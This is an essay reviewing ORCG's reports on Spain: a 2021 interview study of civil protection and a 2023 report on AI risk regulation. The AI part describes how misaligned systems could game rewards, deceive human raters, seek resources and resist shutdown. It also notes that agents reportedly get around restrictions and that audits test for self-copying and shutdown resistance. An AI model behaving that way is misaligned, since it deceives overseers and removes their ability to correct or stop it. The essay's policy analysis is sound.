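# The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales and its reports on catastrophic risk management in Spain

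## Who wrote the reports, and why they chose Spain

The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG, or Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks) is a small research and policy group that studies how governments in the Spanish-speaking world prepare for global disasters. Three researchers started it in 2021 as a project on Spain, which they first called Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (RCG). The longer name appears in its documents by the end of 2023. Its work on Spain is based on two reports, one from November 2021 about civil protection (the public system that plans for and responds to emergencies) and one from June 2023 about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI).

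### Why a single country would prepare for a worldwide risk

ORCG's *Latin America and the Management of Global Catastrophic Risks* defines a global catastrophic risk as one with the potential to do serious harm to human well-being on a worldwide scale. A major volcanic eruption, a pandemic and a nuclear war all qualify. A flood that ruins one province does not, because the harm is local. In *Introducing the new Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team*, Sevilla, JuanGarcia and colleagues (2023) separate natural hazards, including pandemics and giant asteroids, from risks that arise from human activity, such as nuclear war, bioterrorism and emerging technologies. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and no probability, so people can disagree about when a bad epidemic becomes a global catastrophe.

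Spain could do little to stop a nuclear war between other powers, and nothing to stop a supervolcano. In its theory of change, a strategy document for 2024 that explains how the group expects its activities to lead to results, ORCG set out why national and city governments should still plan for such events. Most of these risks can originate anywhere in the world, so prevention has to be a joint effort. And because no country or region can protect all of humanity alone, every country has to be ready to protect its own citizens if prevention fails.

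The group's favourite example is a collapse in harvests after nuclear explosions, a supervolcanic eruption or the impact of a giant asteroid. Particles sent into the atmosphere would block sunlight, and billions of people could die of hunger. A country far from the explosions would still face the food shortage, but its government would have some control over how many people starved. Sevilla and colleagues mention growing more seaweed, relocating and expanding crops, and building greenhouses quickly. ORCG cites 2022 modelling by Xia and colleagues in which conditions for feeding the population would stay relatively favourable in Argentina and Uruguay. It adds that a surplus there could help to feed people elsewhere, so one country's preparation can also benefit others.

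This is a good reply to the objection that national planning is futile. It does not settle how much a government should spend on a rare worldwide disaster when fires and floods come every year, which is the harder question for an emergency service with a fixed budget. ORCG also argues that its region in particular deserves attention, but this argument is weaker. The group found so many opportunities in nine months that it thinks many more probably remain in Latin America, Spain and almost every other part of the world. But a team that looks for the most promising opportunities first should expect later ones to be worse, so a productive first year is only modest evidence about those that remain.

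### The project of 2021

The theory of change came two years after the work on Spain began. The founders, Jaime Sevilla, Juan García and Ángela María Aristizábal, planned and launched the project over a few months in 2021, when the COVID-19 pandemic had made risk management a public concern. The title page of their first report, *Protección Civil y gestión de catástrofes en España* (Sevilla Molina, García Martínez and Aristizábal, 2021), lists a different affiliation for each of them. Sevilla belonged to the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which researches threats to human survival. García worked at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war. Aristizábal was at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

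When Sevilla, García and Aristizábal published the main lessons of their interviews in English, they said they were not experts in law or civil protection, though they had asked civil protection staff to help correct mistakes.

Their aims were large for a team of three. Sevilla (2021), in *Improving the Public Management of Global Catastrophic Risks in Spain*, described a project with two parts: to publish authoritative material in Spanish about global catastrophic risks, and to work with the Spanish government on finding and fixing gaps in public risk management. More specifically, the founders wanted to

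- connect the international community of researchers on these risks with Spanish civil servants;
- get Spanish public bodies into the habit of looking ahead for dangers;
- promote plans to prevent and mitigate priority risks, among them disruption of the food chain, nuclear war, extreme climate change, AI and pandemics;
- build a community of Spanish-speaking experts who could eventually produce policy recommendations;
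- introduce the subject to a wide audience in Spanish.

By December 2021 they had published the report on civil protection and a website with a directory of experts and several articles. The report's purpose was much narrower than the list above. Sevilla Molina and colleagues wrote it to help officials and researchers understand which risks the Spanish authorities prioritise and why, as a basis for later analysis and proposals. It describes the system and ends with some impressions, but does not set out a programme of reform.

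Sevilla gave mostly personal reasons for choosing Spain. All three founders spoke Spanish, two were Spanish, and one lived in Spain, so they shared a language, culture and context with the public servants they wanted to reach. He added that work outside the United Kingdom and the United States seemed relatively neglected by people concerned with global catastrophic risk.

ORCG chose Spain because of language and nationality, not because of the country's own exposure to catastrophic risks or any special power to reduce them. Neglect was also a reason, but it applied almost anywhere outside two countries. ORCG later argued in its theory of change that proposals have to fit each country's institutions and resources, that generic recommendations can be ineffective or even counterproductive, and that officials listen to people they have come to trust. If so, easy access to Spanish officials was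 a practical advantage for a new group, and a better reason for it to start in Spain than it would be for an academic study of which countries matter most.

García, Sevilla and Aristizabal described how they found people to interview, for readers who might want to repeat the process in other countries. They went through the organisation chart of every department of the Spanish government and entered each body with a role in risk management in a spreadsheet, comparing notes in a weekly call. The list grew to 66 public organisations, which they cut to six that seemed especially relevant. They wrote to these six, explained their goals, and asked for interviews with directors and technical staff. Some did not reply at first, but one did, and the founders used that contact to reach others. They thought Sevilla's tie to Cambridge might have helped, but they found that officials were generally happy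 to talk about their work.

The finished report also covers six bodies, but probably not the original six, because the spreadsheet listed national organisations and four of the bodies in the report are regional or municipal. Access therefore seems to have partly determined the selection, which matters when the founders generalise from their interviews to the Spanish system as a whole.

After one interview, the Madrid city government invited the team to help update its emergency plan. García and colleagues were also preparing a workshop for officials and researchers to discuss a regular assessment of new risks and a plan for disruptions to the food chain. They expected to write a second article about risk management in Spain more broadly, and according to Sevilla, they had begun interviewing other organisations for it, particularly in the National Security System.

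### From a Spanish pilot to a hired team

The founders had said from the start that they would like to expand to Latin America in the long term. Their largest public activity of 2022, an essay contest in Spanish, already reached that region. It ran from March to May and was financed by the FTX Future Fund Regranting Program, a grant scheme connected with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Sevilla (2022), in *Results of a Spanish-speaking essay contest about Global Catastrophic Risk*, put the cost at about 10,000 dollars, including prizes, salaries and advertising, and counted 141 valid entries. The website received fewer than 200 visits in January and February and 39,377 during the contest, of which 7,355 came from the Dominican Republic and only 290 from Spain.

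The contest is weak evidence that Spaniards did not care, because the team had promoted it by emailing university professors in Latin American countries and had not added links to track how much traffic the emails brought. The content of the entries is also hard to interpret. Forty-five were not about global catastrophic risks, which Sevilla took as a sign that few Spanish-speakers know the concept. But he also noticed that many texts seemed to have been written for another purpose and submitted in the hope of a prize.

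By the end of that year the plan no longer centred on Spain. In a recruitment notice of 15 December, *Join Riesgos Catastróficos Globales*, Sevilla (2022) called the Spanish work a pilot programme, credited it with the civil protection report and a signed agreement with Madrid's city hall, and named Mexico, Colombia and Chile as the priority countries for similar programmes. He was looking for researchers, managers, operations staff and "scientific diplomats" to build ties with public bodies. He also wanted a further 733,000 dollars to fully cover operations in 2023, and a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that takes in donations on behalf of a project. The group found a sponsor, and its donation page lists Riesgos Catastróficos Globales as a project of the Players Philanthropy Fund, a charitable trust in Maryland.

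The funding target was harder to reach. On 3 March 2023, Sevilla and colleagues introduced the new team and said they had enough money for three months.

The team's seven members were four Colombians, two Mexicans and a Spaniard. Jorge Torres Celis, a geologist, coordinated the projects, and Andrea Castillo Martínez managed operations and finances. Mónica Ulloa Ruiz, an anthropologist, and Daniela Tiznado, a food industry engineer, had the job of bringing research into policy. Roberto Tinoco, a lawyer with eleven years in the public sector, became the science diplomat. Claudette Salinas Leyva, also a lawyer, joined as a research affiliate on governance. Guillem Bas Graells, the Spaniard, joined as an intern and was mainly interested in AI governance. They reported to a board of two founders: Sevilla, who by then directed Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, and García, now a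 research manager at ALLFED. Aristizábal had moved to ITAM, a university in Mexico City, but stayed on as an adviser, as did Clarissa Rios Rojas of CSER.

The announcement listed three provisional priorities. One was food security after an abrupt loss of sunlight, with a focus on Argentina and Uruguay. Another was detecting epidemics in Latin America, where the team wanted to adopt measures that had worked in better-prepared countries and promote newer methods such as genetic monitoring of wastewater. The third was AI regulation, which was the priority that concerned Spain.

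The group had a reason for choosing Spain besides its founders' nationality. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act, a regulation on artificial intelligence, and Spain was to host a regulatory sandbox for it, a supervised trial in which companies test compliance with rules before these apply in full. Sevilla and colleagues saw a chance to influence how Spain, and then the rest of Europe, put the rules into practice. They thought this could in turn affect AI development worldwide, citing work on the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies and governments outside the EU to adopt its standards. They also thought they were well placed to build ties with the Spanish state secretariat for digitalisation and AI and with international experts in AI safety. The argument is plausible, but it holds only if a small group can influence the Spanish trial, the trial influences European practice,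 and European practice matters to developers elsewhere. The team offered it as an expectation and did not yet have results to support it.

When the group announced itself in its new form, it also had no secure funding for its work on Spain. It had enough money for three months, which it planned to spend on a report about food security. It planned to take up epidemics and AI only if more donations arrived.

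### The documents on Spain

The group's own records give two different starting points. *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) Recap 2023* (JorgeTorresC, Ulloa and colleagues, 2023) dates the organisation from February 2023, when the hired team began, and leaves out the founders' earlier project, so its December 2023 list of publications does not include the civil protection report of 2021.

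Of the four reports on the list, only one deals with Spain, and it covers the management of AI risk. The others cover food security in Argentina after an abrupt loss of sunlight, emerging infectious diseases in Guatemala, and the management of global catastrophic risks in Latin America. JorgeTorresC and colleagues also list shorter material on AI risk in Spain: a web article with proposals for the Spanish regulatory sandbox, a recorded presentation of the AI report, and a set of infographics. Several papers on the EU's AI Act are relevant to Spain as a member state but are not about the country.

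The December 2023 list does not include the broader article on Spanish risk management that the founders had planned in 2021, or any report titled "Informe sobre la gestión de riesgos catastróficos globales en España". The planned article is also absent from *Riesgos Catastróficos Globales*, a collection of six early forum posts that runs from the launch of the website to the results of the essay contest.

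## The 2021 report on civil protection

For their report, Sevilla Molina and colleagues interviewed one official from each of the six bodies, two at each level of government.

| Level | Body | Official interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| State | Dirección General de Protección Civil y Emergencias (DGPCyE), the Interior Ministry body at the head of civil protection | Leonardo Marcos González, director |
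| State | Unidad Militar de Emergencias (UME), the military unit for emergency response | Lieutenant Colonel Juan Esteban Rodas |
| Region | Madrid's security and emergencies agency | Carlos Novillo Piris, director |
| Region | Andalusia's directorate for emergencies and civil protection | Agustín Muñoz Martín, director |
| City | Madrid's directorate for emergencies and civil protection | Enrique López Ventura, director |
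| City | Seville's civil protection service | Francisco Manuel Pérez Costa, head |

The interviewers asked what each body does, which risks it prepares for and how it chooses them, what happens when an emergency fits no existing plan, and how the dangers might change in the coming years. The questions varied somewhat between interviews, but everyone was asked about COVID-19. The interviewers summarized most of the answers, with a few direct quotations.

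Madrid and Seville are the capitals of the two regions in the sample, so the sample is a sensible way to learn how the national, regional and municipal levels of civil protection fit together. But it leaves out fifteen of Spain's seventeen regions and every small town. Madrid is also an unusual city because, as López Ventura explained, it has ample resources of its own and depends less on its region than other cities do.

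The interviews also left out two national bodies, which matter more for a study of catastrophic risk because their officials may be the most likely to think about rare and very large threats. In the comments on *Takeaways from our interviews of Spanish Civil Protection servants* (Sevilla, García and Aristizábal, 2021), an English summary of the results, Sevilla said that the team could not talk to the CCAES, the Health Ministry's centre for health alerts and emergencies, which other officials regarded as responsible for pandemics. He also warned that the National Security System, which deals with threats to the country as a whole, might have a different attitude to global catastrophic risks.

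### How Spain handles an emergency

The DGPCyE is at the top of the system. It sets the structure and minimum contents of all emergency plans and can call on state resources such as the police, the UME and the weather agency. Each region has an organisation that coordinates the emergency services there. Every municipality with more than 20,000 inhabitants must have its own civil protection team and plans.

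A 2015 law requires the authorities to write special plans for floods, earthquakes, tsunamis, volcanoes, severe weather, forest fires, air accidents, accidents in the transport of dangerous goods, accidents at sites with chemical, biological, nuclear or radioactive substances, and war. Marcos told the interviewers that the law covers the most important risks in terms of frequency, but Sevilla Molina and colleagues found the reasoning behind this selection unclear. Fires and floods are common, but the most recent precedent for a tsunami is centuries old, and nuclear and air accidents seem to be included because authorities have a history of managing them. Regions can add their own plans. Andalusia has one for coastal pollution, and the Madrid region wrote plans for terrorist attacks and pandemics in response to crises.

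Private organisations must also have a self-protection plan for any site whose size or activity could give rise to an emergency. The plan sets out the foreseeable risks and what people at the site should do about them. Pérez Costa's team in Seville helps organisations write these plans and keeps them on file. Most of the plans deal mainly with fire, and to a lesser extent with medical emergencies such as falls and heart attacks.

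The PLEGEM, the general state emergency plan, applies to emergencies that fit none of these plans. The government approved it on 15 December 2020. Its text in the official gazette, BOE's *Plan Estatal General de Emergencias de Protección Civil* (2020), covers unspecific emergencies and crises of low probability but very high impact, and mostly describes who does what. The DGPCyE monitors possible emergencies at all times. If a regional emergency may need outside help, the Interior Ministry can declare a pre-emergency and gather the relevant state bodies in a committee, but the region remains in charge of the response. The interior minister takes over only in an emergency of national interest, normally with the head of the UME directing operations.

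Most emergencies are first handled at a lower level of government. In Madrid, the city's director of emergencies proposes activating the municipal plan, and the mayor approves it. Officials then decide whom they need, gather them at the city's emergency centre and plan a response. The group might include fire chiefs during a fire, or health professionals and undertakers during a pandemic, and it meets once or twice a day while the emergency lasts. In Seville, command passes from one specialist to another as the most urgent part of the problem changes. Activating the plan there gives the mayor access to a much larger pool of regional resources.

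A region that needs the UME has to go through several offices:

1. The regional authority asks the central government's delegate in the region.
2. The delegate passes the request to the DGPCyE.
3. The DGPCyE forwards it to the defence policy directorate in the Ministry of Defence.
4. The directorate orders the UME to deploy.

Rodas explained that the region or its emergency call centre usually contacts the UME in advance, so that it can prepare and leave as soon as the order arrives. The unit has only about 1% of the personnel that civil protection can mobilise. Its five battalions train for forest fires, winter storms, floods and earthquakes, and change their equipment with the seasons. A group in Madrid also handles technological and environmental emergencies, such as chemical accidents and an invasive species in the Guadiana river.

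The procedure suits a forest fire, where someone sees the danger, the region knows what help it needs and the soldiers have trained for the job, but most of these conditions are missing in a pandemic.

### COVID-19 as a test

The civil protection officials saw pandemics as the responsibility of the Ministry of Health, and of the CCAES in particular. Sevilla said their services "basically did nothing" until the government declared a state of alarm in March 2020. He knew that the CCAES had an early warning system, but he did not know how it had reacted to the virus, or whether the decision to activate civil protection came from the CCAES, civil protection itself or higher up.

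After the order came, officials set up state, regional and municipal committees of public health experts, civil protection staff and other specialists. The DGPCyE organised the disinfection of public buildings and care homes, distributed masks at transport hubs and ran an awareness campaign with the Red Cross. At the time of Muñoz's interview, 225 municipal emergency plans were active in Andalusia because of the pandemic.

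The UME deployed on 15 March, under a different procedure from the usual chain of requests. Its first task was to convey to the public how serious the situation was. It then disinfected critical infrastructure and care homes, supported funeral services to keep them from collapsing, transported patients, and set up shelters and field hospitals. Sevilla criticized some of this work, saying that the soldiers lacked expertise in pandemics and that their orders to disinfect continued even after it was obvious that the virus was airborne and that disinfection helped little.

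Overall, he judged the civil protection response "good and prompt once they were ordered to act", and thought that bringing several kinds of expert together locally was about as good as the lack of preparation allowed. But the services could not anticipate the pandemic or react to early signs, and their own forces were not ready for it. He thought it would have helped to know in advance which experts to consult at each level.

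The criticism is better supported than the praise. Officials described a system that started to act after the state of alarm, while the claim that it then worked well relies on self-assessments by the people in charge, without figures on speed or results. But it is hard to blame civil protection alone for failing to anticipate the crisis. If the CCAES gave no clear warning, or gave one that nobody passed on, the fault may lie in how Spain divides responsibility between health and emergency services. Interviewing the CCAES would have been the obvious way to find out.

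The PLEGEM did not exist during the first wave, so COVID-19 tested the arrangements that came before it. Marcos presented the new plan as a framework for risks such as pandemics. According to the text in the BOE, a state of alarm over a crisis outside civil protection can activate the plan in a support phase, in which civil protection makes its organisation and procedures available to whoever is in charge. This gives a formal basis to much of what the services did in spring 2020. But the support phase follows a government declaration, so it does little to address the weeks before the declaration, when Sevilla thought the system had failed.

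Muñoz expected Andalusia to write a plan for pandemics so that it would not depend only on its general plan. López Ventura said the difficulty in a new kind of emergency was identifying which resources to deploy and which experts to involve, and he gave the importance of undertakers during the pandemic as an example.

### What the system prepares for

The main finding of Sevilla Molina and colleagues is that civil protection specialists take resilience seriously and design general plans to work whatever the threat, but rarely try to foresee risks not on the legal list. Several interviewees' comments are consistent with this finding. Pérez Costa called strategic preparation more reactive than proactive, though improving, and said that plans have historically followed a catastrophe. López Ventura thought that reacting already came naturally to his service and that it had learned to value planning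 ahead. Rodas said that the UME covers what it can, and that without more resources, any new priority would displace an old one.

Marcos, the head of the DGPCyE, roughly estimated that two thirds of its effort goes into preparation, with the rest split equally between response and recovery. Even if the estimate is accurate, it seems to contradict the previous point only slightly. Preparation, as he uses the term, includes writing response plans, tabletop exercises, training and drills, and an organisation can spend most of its time on these while preparing almost entirely for emergencies it already knows.

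The PLEGEM has the same limitation. Although it is meant to deal with the unexpected, its risk analysis relies on the existing special and regional plans. It sets out how officials should organise themselves when a new kind of disaster arrives, but it includes no separate method for identifying one beforehand.

There were exceptions. Marcos said that the DGPCyE was studying cascading risks, in which one emergency causes another, as when a tsunami led to the Fukushima nuclear accident. He also mentioned solar storms that could temporarily disable the electricity grid. Muñoz wanted to know what kinds of civil emergency a cyberattack could cause, and his directorate was working with universities and satellite data to estimate the danger from tsunamis. He acknowledged that it was doing the tsunami work mainly because the rules required it. This is a reason to put rare risks on the list, since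 officials seem to do serious work on remote dangers when the law requires it.

A reader asked Sevilla how open the officials were to planning for global catastrophic risks. He replied that, in his personal opinion, they would not consider plans for specific risks at that time. They wanted to improve their general ability to respond but had "no patience for hypotheticals", and they thought advance planning was nearly useless for risks that do not recur. They believed the general plans should deal with something like a solar storm. One senior official thought a specific plan for solar storms was possible, but only with technical and political coordination at the European level.

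The officials had a reasonable case, since nobody can write a plan for every conceivable disaster, plans cost money to maintain, and a flexible organisation can help in any disaster. Seville had no special plan for heatwaves or COVID-19 and used its general municipal plan for both. But flexibility works best with resources that already exist. A committee can meet within hours of a new threat, but it cannot train a military unit in infection control in that time, and it loses days if nobody knows which experts to call. The shortfall would be much larger in the founders' example of a worldwide collapse in harvests, because the response would need crops, greenhouses and food stocks that a committee could not produce.

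Six interviews are enough to describe the structure of the system, which is also set out in law. Several officials at different levels gave similar accounts of its reactive habits, but six interviews are too few to show how common those habits are across Spain. Sevilla and colleagues described their broader observations as personal impressions rather than hard facts. At least one of them had also taken a position before the report came out. In September, JuanGarcia (2021) had argued in *The catastrophic primacy of reactivity over proactivity in governmental risk assessment* that governments prepare seriously only after a catastrophe has taken them by surprise. He drew on two British cases, a volcanic eruption in Iceland and COVID-19. He may well be right, but someone who already holds this view will easily find support for it in an interview.

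The report diagnoses problems but makes no formal recommendations. A reader could derive some from it, such as a regular search for new risks or a directory of experts for unusual emergencies.

### Madrid's new plan and the work planned for 2022

Sevilla and colleagues found the officials very open to collaboration and keen to improve the system, including with new technology such as drones and mobile alerts. The most concrete result was the agreement with Madrid's city hall, which Sevilla announced in December 2021 and a year later described as signed.

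Madrid had already started to update its emergency plan by the time of the interviews. López Ventura told the interviewers that the city had held a public tender for the new plan and for a study of its emergency resources, and that Atos, a multinational technology consultancy, had won it. The city government approved the finished plan on 19 January 2023, replacing one from 2014 (Ayuntamiento de Madrid, 2023).

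The new plan covers nineteen types of risk and goes well beyond the state's list. It includes health and biological emergencies, cyberattacks, and the loss of basic services and essential supplies, and it rates the city's risk from pandemics as high. It also has a directory of contacts and a catalogue of resources, which address the problem López Ventura had described. The founders wanted changes of this kind, but it is unknown whether they contributed to any of them. In the plan's introduction, the Ayuntamiento de Madrid attributes the update to a unanimous agreement among the five parties on the city council and to the major emergencies of recent years, and does not mention the group.

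The team also planned a workshop for officials and an article on interviews with the National Security System. It is unclear whether the workshop took place, and the group's later records do not list the article. The group's published work on Spain therefore does not cover this national body, which could have put the findings on civil protection in context.

### Changes since 2021

Spain's National Security Council approved a new civil protection strategy on 15 October 2024. The *Estrategia Nacional de Protección Civil 2024* (BOE, 2024) calls for a move from managing emergencies to managing risk, with prevention ahead of response where possible. One of its 58 lines of action is to study whether artificial intelligence could help detect risks early and analyse cascading ones. Another is to consider adding risks to the official catalogue, starting with landslides and objects that enter the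 atmosphere from space. This is progress, since few officials in 2021 seemed interested in risks outside the catalogue, but considering new risks is still far from planning for them.

The government can add risks to the list without a new law, although Sevilla and colleagues wrote that it would need one. The 2015 law, which the Ayuntamiento de Madrid quotes in its plan, already let the government add them through a regulation called the Norma Básica. Under the version that replaced it in June 2023, the government can extend the list by royal decree, on a proposal from the Interior Ministry and after a report from the National Civil Protection Council. Priorities are therefore a bigger obstacle than the law.

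The 2024 strategy, as published in the BOE, mentions the lessons of COVID-19 and the danger of accidental or deliberate releases of pathogens. But its list of the most relevant risks defines biological risk as accidents at sites that use or store biological substances. This definition still leaves out ordinary pandemics, in which a new virus spreads naturally.

On 29 October 2024, two weeks after the council approved the strategy, floods devastated parts of the province of Valencia. By 26 November, 222 people had died. Marín-Carballo, Diago-Navarro and García-Vaz (2024), in a discussion paper for the Barcelona health research institute ISGlobal, report that the state weather agency had warned on 25 October of a high probability of intense rain. Most people received an alert only after the rain had begun, when many could no longer leave. The regional minister responsible for emergencies did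 not know until late afternoon or evening on 29 October that the authorities could send warnings to mobile phones. Marcos had told the interviewers in 2021 that the DGPCyE planned to introduce such a service before June 2022.

He had also given an example of a weather warning that worked. Before Storm Filomena, an alert from the same agency led the DGPCyE to strengthen coordination. (The report dates the storm to January 2020, but it struck in January 2021.) A forecast evidently does not guarantee early action, even for a hazard the authorities know well. Marín-Carballo and colleagues blame a weak culture of preparedness and a sense of invulnerability among institutions and the public, but note that a full evaluation was still to come.

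The Valencia floods support part of the 2021 diagnosis. As with COVID-19, most of the visible action came late, and this time there had definitely been a clear warning. But the floods also suggest that Sevilla Molina and colleagues overestimated the system's ability to respond to familiar emergencies, perhaps because they heard about it from the people who ran it. Floods were already on the list of risks, so a longer list would not have helped.

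## The 2023 report on artificial intelligence

Riesgos Catastróficos Globales published its second report, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management in Spain*, in June 2023. Spanish law did not require an emergency plan for dangers from AI, and the report approached them through product regulation instead of civil protection. Unlike the report on civil protection, it sets out a programme of reform, with nine recommendations, most of which name the bodies that should act. Six members of the team wrote it, and the first author was Guillem Bas Graells, who had joined as an intern.

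### A draft law and a place to test it

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft covered AI in every sector except the military and sorted systems by risk. It banned a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. Most of its requirements applied to high-risk systems, meaning AI for sensitive areas such as infrastructure, education, employment, policing and border control. Providers of these systems would have to identify and reduce risks, control the quality of their development work, and monitor the systems after putting them on the market. In most cases, providers would also assess their own compliance.

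By June 2023 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, had each proposed changes. According to *La propuesta de «Ley de Inteligencia Artificial»* (2023), a Spanish legal article, they reached an agreement on 8 December.

Spain could influence the result because it would hold the presidency of the Council during the last negotiations, in the second half of 2023, and was to host the first sandbox for the Act. The Spanish government and the Commission had presented the sandbox in June 2022, with a budget of about 4.3 million euros, and expected it to last three years. When the report came out, the government had published only a draft of the decree that would start the sandbox.

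That spring the group had published a web article with four proposals for the sandbox: independent audits, detection of the most advanced models, simulated attacks and a database of incidents. The June report develops these four and adds five more.

The team consulted Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist and former member of the Spanish government's advisory council on AI. He thought a trial could waste time and money because the regulation did not yet exist and its rules might change. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales saw an advantage in starting early, since Spain could try out additional measures and adjust its guidelines as it learned.

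Toni Lorente of The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, raised the separate concern that the sandbox's results might not apply to general-purpose systems if it did not test them. The group expected small and medium-sized companies to play a large part in the trial and acknowledged that Spain had no very large training projects. The sandbox was therefore least able to test the group's strictest proposals, which concern the most powerful models. The group replied that a country has to develop its monitoring in intermediate steps before it can monitor such models. This is reasonable, but it means the trial would help Spain prepare for the measures that matter most to catastrophic risk rather than test them.

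### Whom the team consulted

The team reviewed academic research, policy papers and government documents, mapped the organisations with a role in AI regulation, and interviewed twelve people. Ten were researchers or policy experts. The other two were Beatriz García del Pozo of INCIBE, the national cybersecurity institute, and Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish member of the European Parliament. He later wrote the foreword to a second version in Spanish, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales' *Gestión de riesgos de la inteligencia artificial en España* (2023).

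This sample is almost the opposite of the one in 2021, when every interviewee was a public official. The group said it had less access to institutions because the law was still under discussion and the sandbox had not formally begun. The interviews are therefore a better guide to what specialists wanted from a regulator than to what a Spanish regulator could do.

None of the interviewees worked for a company that builds large models. Two of them, Lawrence Chan of the Alignment Research Center and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, worked for organisations that test such models for dangerous abilities, and the group recommended more of this testing. Pablo Villalobos worked at Epoch, which Sevilla directed. The interviewees may well be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different interests would be.

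### Eight threats

The group calls a threat adversarial when an agent directly causes the harm. The agent can be a state, a criminal, a terrorist or an AI system itself. A structural threat comes from the wide use of AI or its use in very important decisions, and has no single culprit.

| Type | Threat | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Cyberattacks and other unauthorised access | Language models that write fraudulent emails for individual targets |
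| Adversarial | Development of strategic technologies | A model that generated 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in under six hours |
| Adversarial | Manipulation of users | Simple algorithms that influenced people's political and dating preferences |
| Structural | Job loss | A Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could automate nearly 300 million jobs |
| Structural | Economic inequality | Large providers that gain data from their users, improve their systems and so attract more users |
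| Structural | Amplification of bias | COMPAS, an algorithm in US courts that wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants |
| Structural | Epistemic insecurity (difficulty in telling true information from false) | Websites that mass-produce false news with AI |
| Structural | Automation of critical decisions | A Soviet false alarm in 1983, when a human supervisor decided to wait for more evidence |

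In a separate overview, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales explained how it had chosen these categories. It reviewed the literature, asked four outside experts for concrete risks, and started from an existing division into accidents, misuse and structural risks. It then merged accidents with misuse, because a misaligned system and a human criminal could do harm by the same means. It also based each risk on modest, existing evidence, because it assumed policymakers would underestimate anything that sounded speculative. For this reason, the 2023 report discusses biased loans and fake news at length.

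A reader suggested ranking the risks, and the group replied that this was outside the scope of its work. This leaves a gap for an official with a limited budget who has to choose between preparing for a new biological weapon and preparing for unfair hiring software. The recommendations are also uneven, since most deal with dangerous systems and their misuse, while job loss and inequality appear mainly as scenarios for officials to rehearse.

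### How a system could cause harm by itself

The group called an AI system misaligned if it acts competently but not as its developers intended. The group expected the greatest danger from systems that combine advanced abilities with planning and an understanding of their own situation.

One source of misalignment is a badly specified goal. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards and may find an unforeseen way to collect them. For example, a system trained to make money on the stock market might manipulate the market if its developers had not properly ruled out illegal behaviour.

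A goal can also seem right in training and turn out to be wrong when conditions change. For example, a language model trained with human ratings to give correct answers could instead learn to give answers that the raters believe are correct. Nobody could tell the difference while the raters judged well, but the model would deceive them when they were mistaken.

These faults would matter much less if people could always switch the system off. But some intermediate goals, such as obtaining money or computing power and continuing to run, are useful for almost any final goal. A system that plans well could therefore resist a shutdown simply because it cannot complete its task once it is off.

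The evidence for these claims was uneven in 2023. Researchers had already described systems that exploited loopholes in their rewards. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales cited an OpenAI experiment as evidence for the behaviour that would make a system hard to control. Two teams of AI players in a game of hide-and-seek learned to use blocks and ramps without any direct reward for doing so. The experiment is good evidence that a system can discover useful means to an end, but none of the players resisted their operators. Among the interviewees, Chan thought that models were still far from significant thresholds, while Hobbhahn thought they were approaching dangerous capabilities.

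The evidence has grown since then. By 2026, AI developers were reporting that their own models, when working as agents, sometimes got around a restriction instead of stopping.

The group also wrote, wrongly, that the average respondent in a 2019 survey saw a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2036. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reports the survey, gives the year as 2060, based on 296 researchers. It defines human-level intelligence as machines that together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The second Spanish version repeats the error. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, had read expert opinion as implying about a 20% chance by 2036 and 50% by 2060, so the group may have attached the 50% figure to the wrong year.

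The correct figure was also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found that people gave timelines 57% shorter when asked for the year in which a given probability would be reached than when asked for the probability by a given year. A 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, put a similar milestone at 2047, thirteen years earlier than its 2022 survey had. None of the report's nine recommendations depends on a particular date, so the error weakens the introduction more than the proposals.

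### The nine recommendations

Six of the nine recommendations involve AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, which the government had not yet set up. Two involve SEDIA, the state secretariat for digitalisation and AI.

| Recommendation | Who would act |
|---|---|
| Detect frontier models by training compute | AESIA, SEDIA, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and the industry association AMETIC |
| Strengthen internal and external audits | AESIA, the accreditation body ENAC, and the AI forums OdiseIA and AI4People |
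| Simulate attacks and other scenarios | AESIA, INCIBE, the Joint Cyberspace Command and the relevant ministries |
| Clarify duties of risk management | AESIA |
| Collect incidents and risks in databases | AESIA and INCIBE |
| Keep original providers responsible | AESIA |
| Plan how to withdraw harmful systems | SEDIA |
| Include foundation models in the Act | No body named |
| Set norms for military AI | No body named |

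**Finding the most powerful models.** The group wanted the authorities to search the Act's planned register of AI systems for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a level that only GPT-4 was thought to have passed. Companies would register such models at least three months before release and, in the long term, report large training projects before starting them. The state would also track advanced chips and make access to public supercomputers depend on good risk management.

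Compute has practical advantages. It is measurable, it takes up physical space and electricity, and companies are less reluctant to disclose it than other details. But it is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. The group cited an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, after three years a developer could match a model at the threshold with a sixteenth of the compute, about 6 × 10²³ operations, and avoid the rule. The group proposed revising the threshold as the technology changes, which works only if the authorities revise it often.

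Baeza-Yates objected that a technology can have a large ethical impact however little compute it uses. This is true, but the group used compute to decide which models needed extra scrutiny, not to exempt smaller systems from the Act, and that use is more defensible. The procedure also had a gap, because the draft required companies to describe their computing resources in internal technical documents. A search of the public register would therefore not have been enough without a further duty to report.

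The report proposed that outside auditors examine a frontier model's developer, the model itself and its applications. The group gave priority to tests of the model, in which auditors check whether it can gather resources, copy itself or resist a shutdown. To prevent leaks, auditors would use the model through a controlled connection or on the developer's own hardware. Private organisations would carry out the audits at the developer's expense and report to AESIA. For most other high-risk systems, internal checks would be enough if a separate team carried them out and reported to the company's board.

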